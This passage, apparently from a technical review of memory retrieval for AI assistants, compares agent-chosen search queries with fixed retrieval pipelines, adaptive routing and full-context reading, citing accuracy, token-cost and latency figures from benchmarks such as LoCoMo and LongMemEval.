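On average the agent's queries scored 2.8 points higher than the pipeline's, mostly because of the general questions. On the two specialised collections, the user's own words scored higher than either system's queries. Both systems mostly rewrote a question as a passage that answers it, so they were searching with a guess. This can pull in documents that fit the guess, as "Corvane" did in Luna's searches.

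The agent was worse than the pipeline at picking out the most relevant documents. With its reranker, the pipeline averaged 49.5 on the finance and grammar collections, against 43.9 for the agent and 45.5 for a plain search. The agent could have improved its results by searching again, but it did so only 10% of the time, and when it did, 53% of the documents were the same as before.

Better retrieval didn't always lead to better answers. On the finance questions, the pipeline's answers scored 2.7 to 3.7 points higher than the agent's with three sizes of the Qwen3 model, but the agent's scored 7 points higher with the smallest.

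The agent used 2.7 times as many input tokens as the pipeline on the finance questions and 3.6 times as many on the grammar forum. It also took 1.4 to 1.5 times as long, even though it never ran for more than three turns. None of the four collections is built around two-step questions, where an agent should have its largest advantage, so these results are weak evidence about the Priya Nair case.

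### Deciding when to search

Much of the cost of an agent comes from searching when it doesn't need to. Tang and colleagues describe three ways to decide how much retrieval a question gets:

- The software can watch the model's uncertainty and search when the model is unsure of its next sentence. Models are poor judges of what they know, so this signal is unreliable.
- A separately trained classifier can sort the questions. It needs labelled examples, and it gets worse if the model or the collection changes.
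- The model itself can decide, which takes at least one extra pass. If the search it avoids is a simple keyword lookup, the decision costs more than the search.

Only the classifier, if it reads nothing but the user's question, keeps the selection channel fully closed.

The survey's example of a classifier is Adaptive-RAG, an early system that answers each question with no search, one search or several rounds of search. These routes took 0.35, 3.08 and 27.18 seconds per question, and the classifier sent them 9%, 53% and 38% of the questions. That works out to an average of about 12 seconds per question, less than half the time of running several rounds for everything. On questions that needed only one search, running several rounds took nine times as long and lowered the F1 score of the answers by 3.7 points.

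Ferrazzi and colleagues' results show that an agent can also search too little. On finance and grammar, the agent was slightly better than the router at telling which questions needed a search. But it searched for only 49.3% of the factual claims that it should have checked, compared with 84.4% for the router. (Their text blames needless searching for the agent's low score, but their own figures imply that about 94% of its searches on that collection were warranted.)

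### Reading everything

A developer can avoid missed and selective searches by putting the whole store in the context. Tang and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Zhuowan Li and others in which long-context reading beat retrieval by 3.6% to 13.1% on average but cost much more. Models have changed a lot since then, and newer results depend on how much text there is to read.

Conversations in the LoCoMo benchmark are about 23,600 tokens long, according to *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (2026), while those in the LongMemEval benchmark average about 101,600, according to *Beyond the Context Window* (2026). *RecMem* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini scored 84.8 on LoCoMo with the full conversation and 54.4 with a simple search that returned three chunks. Three chunks is a small amount, so a better-tuned search would probably have narrowed the gap.

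On LongMemEval, the advantage of reading the full history mostly disappears. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna answered 84.0% of questions correctly with the full history and 82.0% after one round of retrieval. Weaker models did much better with retrieval. Qwen3.6-27B scored 77.6% with it and 68.4% without it, and the smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored 70.2% and 58.6%. In *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?*, accuracy was 63.0% with the full history and 66.8% with three selected turns of the conversation, a difference that could be due to chance. The full history used 209 times as many tokens and cost 29 times as much per question ($0.0169 against $0.00058).

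Accuracy also depends on what is in the store. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), which tests agents on information about building projects, reports 83.2% accuracy when the context held every earlier user message, and lower accuracy when it also held the assistant's replies. A developer who loads the whole store into context may therefore get better accuracy by leaving those replies out of it.

At the prices in *Beyond the Context Window*, a searchable store is cheaper than reading the whole conversation from the second question on. Extracting facts from a LongMemEval conversation cost $0.0435 once, and each question answered from 20 retrieved facts then cost $0.0013, for a total of $0.0448 for the first question. Reading the whole conversation with GPT-5-mini cost $0.0293 per question.

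#### Why repeated searching gets expensive

An agent can cost more than reading everything, because each call to the model processes the whole context again. Suppose the context starts with b tokens and each search adds a tokens. An agent that searches n times makes n + 1 calls, with a total input of

```
(n + 1) · b  +  a · n(n + 1)/2
```

With b = 500 and a = 1,000, three searches take 8,000 input tokens, while loading the same three results at once would take 3,500. Ten searches take 60,500. From the sixth search on, the agent has processed more text than it would by reading a whole LoCoMo conversation once. Providers often charge less for repeated text, in which case the cost grows more slowly than the token count.

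*LMEB* (2026) measured token use on LoCoMo for an agent that searches for exact strings of text. The agent used an average of 80,300 tokens on a question that needed one fact and 208,600 on a question that needed several, both well above the length of a conversation.

### Agents searching a frozen memory

*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests a setup very close to model-chosen retrieval from read-only memory. A model first organises past conversations into linked documents and keeps the original messages. To answer a question, an agent can only search, list and read these files. Its context starts with a short file of standing preferences, the most recent notes and a list of files, and the agent chooses what else to read. The table compares this agent with the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, reading the full history.

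| Benchmark and question type | Full history (% correct) | Agent searches (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, one fact | 94.2 | 94.5 |
| LoCoMo, several facts combined | 80.9 | 83.3 |
| LoCoMo, dates and order of events | 72.6 | 88.2 |
| LongMemEval, facts from several sessions | 51.1 | 58.7 |
| LongMemEval, dates and order of events | 42.1 | 73.3 |
| LongMemEval, a fact that later changed | 92.3 | 77.6 |
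| LoCoMo, all questions | 84.2 | 89.0 |
| LongMemEval, all questions | 65.8 | 76.5 |

The agent did much better on questions about time, but the store had separate files for each date, so some of that gain comes from how the notes were organised. There was almost nothing to gain on questions about single facts in the shorter conversations.

The agent lost 14.7 points on facts that later changed, probably because a search can return an old note without the newer one that replaced it. An assistant that finds only Harlow's 2025 price can't tell that a 2026 price exists, whereas a model with the full history has both in its context.

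Fu and colleagues also removed the preloaded parts one at a time. Without the preferences file, accuracy on LoCoMo stayed the same, and without the recent notes it fell by 1.3 points, which is within sampling error. An agent that can search apparently finds most of what it needs anyway. However, LoCoMo has no questions specifically about preferences or standing instructions, the notes a developer has most reason to preload.

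### Choosing queries or just searching more

An agent's advantage over fixed retrieval could come from choosing better queries, but also from searching more often, reading more text or using a stronger model. Most comparisons change several of these at once.

| Comparison | Gain for the searching agent or extra round | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrazzi and colleagues, query rewriting | 2.8 points of NDCG@10 | Little besides who rewrote the query and how |
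| LMEB, on LoCoMo | 5.0 points of NDCG@10 on one-fact questions, 7.7 on the rest | A much larger model and many more tokens |
| He and colleagues, two rounds instead of one, on LongMemEval | 2.0 to 8.0 points of accuracy | An extra round of retrieval |
| Fu and colleagues, agent instead of full history | 4.7 points on LoCoMo, 10.7 on LongMemEval | Reorganised notes and a much shorter context |

He and colleagues saw the largest gain, from 82.0% to 90.0%, with Luna, which they tested on only a fifth of the LongMemEval questions. They were testing whether elaborate memory systems beat plain retrieval (many didn't), so the gain can't be credited to query choice alone.

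*MemRetriever* (2026) compared a single embedding search that returned five notes with agents that could search repeatedly. On LongMemEval, answers from the single search scored 77.2%, while the agents scored 82.8% with Qwen3.7-Max and 83.4% with DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The agents' top five results contained about as much of the relevant evidence as the single search's (92.9% and 91.0%, against 91.5%), but their top three contained more (90.6% and 89.7%, against 86.1%). On this benchmark, the agents seem to have gained more from ranking the right notes higher than from finding notes that the single search had missed. A fixed pipeline with a good reranker might get some of the same gain.

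More searching alone doesn't reliably help. Adaptive-RAG lost accuracy when it forced several rounds on simple questions, and Pagadala and colleagues' agents did no better when each search returned 20 results instead of five. On BEAM-100K, another benchmark of long conversations, Fu and colleagues found that raising GPT-6 Luna's reasoning effort from high to extra high improved its answers while it searched less and used fewer tokens. They think better-aimed queries may explain this. If so, a fixed design can't make up for losing those queries just by returning more results.

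### Which assistants lose the most

Fixed retrieval loses little when an assistant's store fits comfortably in the context. A few thousand tokens of preferences and conventions can go into every session at little cost, leaving the model nothing to select. For a larger store, a single search with the user's message is often enough if users ask for single facts and name them. *Leto* (2026) attributes the success of plain retrieval on LoCoMo and LongMemEval to questions that identify the information they need. He et al. found that keyword matching alone scored above 50% on some memory benchmarks, so high scores for fixed retrieval there may not carry over to vaguer requests.

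A search for "Order the usual from Harlow" may return notes about Harlow's prices, while a model choosing its own query could work out that it needs the last few orders. Fixed retrieval loses the most accuracy when requests are vague or need several steps and the store is too big to load. Research assistants are the clearest case, since search agents rarely answer hard questions correctly without a document that contains the answer.

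An assistant that gets both kinds of request can use both kinds of retrieval, with a classifier like Adaptive-RAG's choosing between them from the user's question alone. If the questions divided as they did in that study, 62% would need at most one search. The software could run those searches with the user's message as the query, and the model would write queries only for the other 38%. The classifier would sometimes send a two-step question to the single search, and nothing in the assistant's context would show that a second search had been needed.
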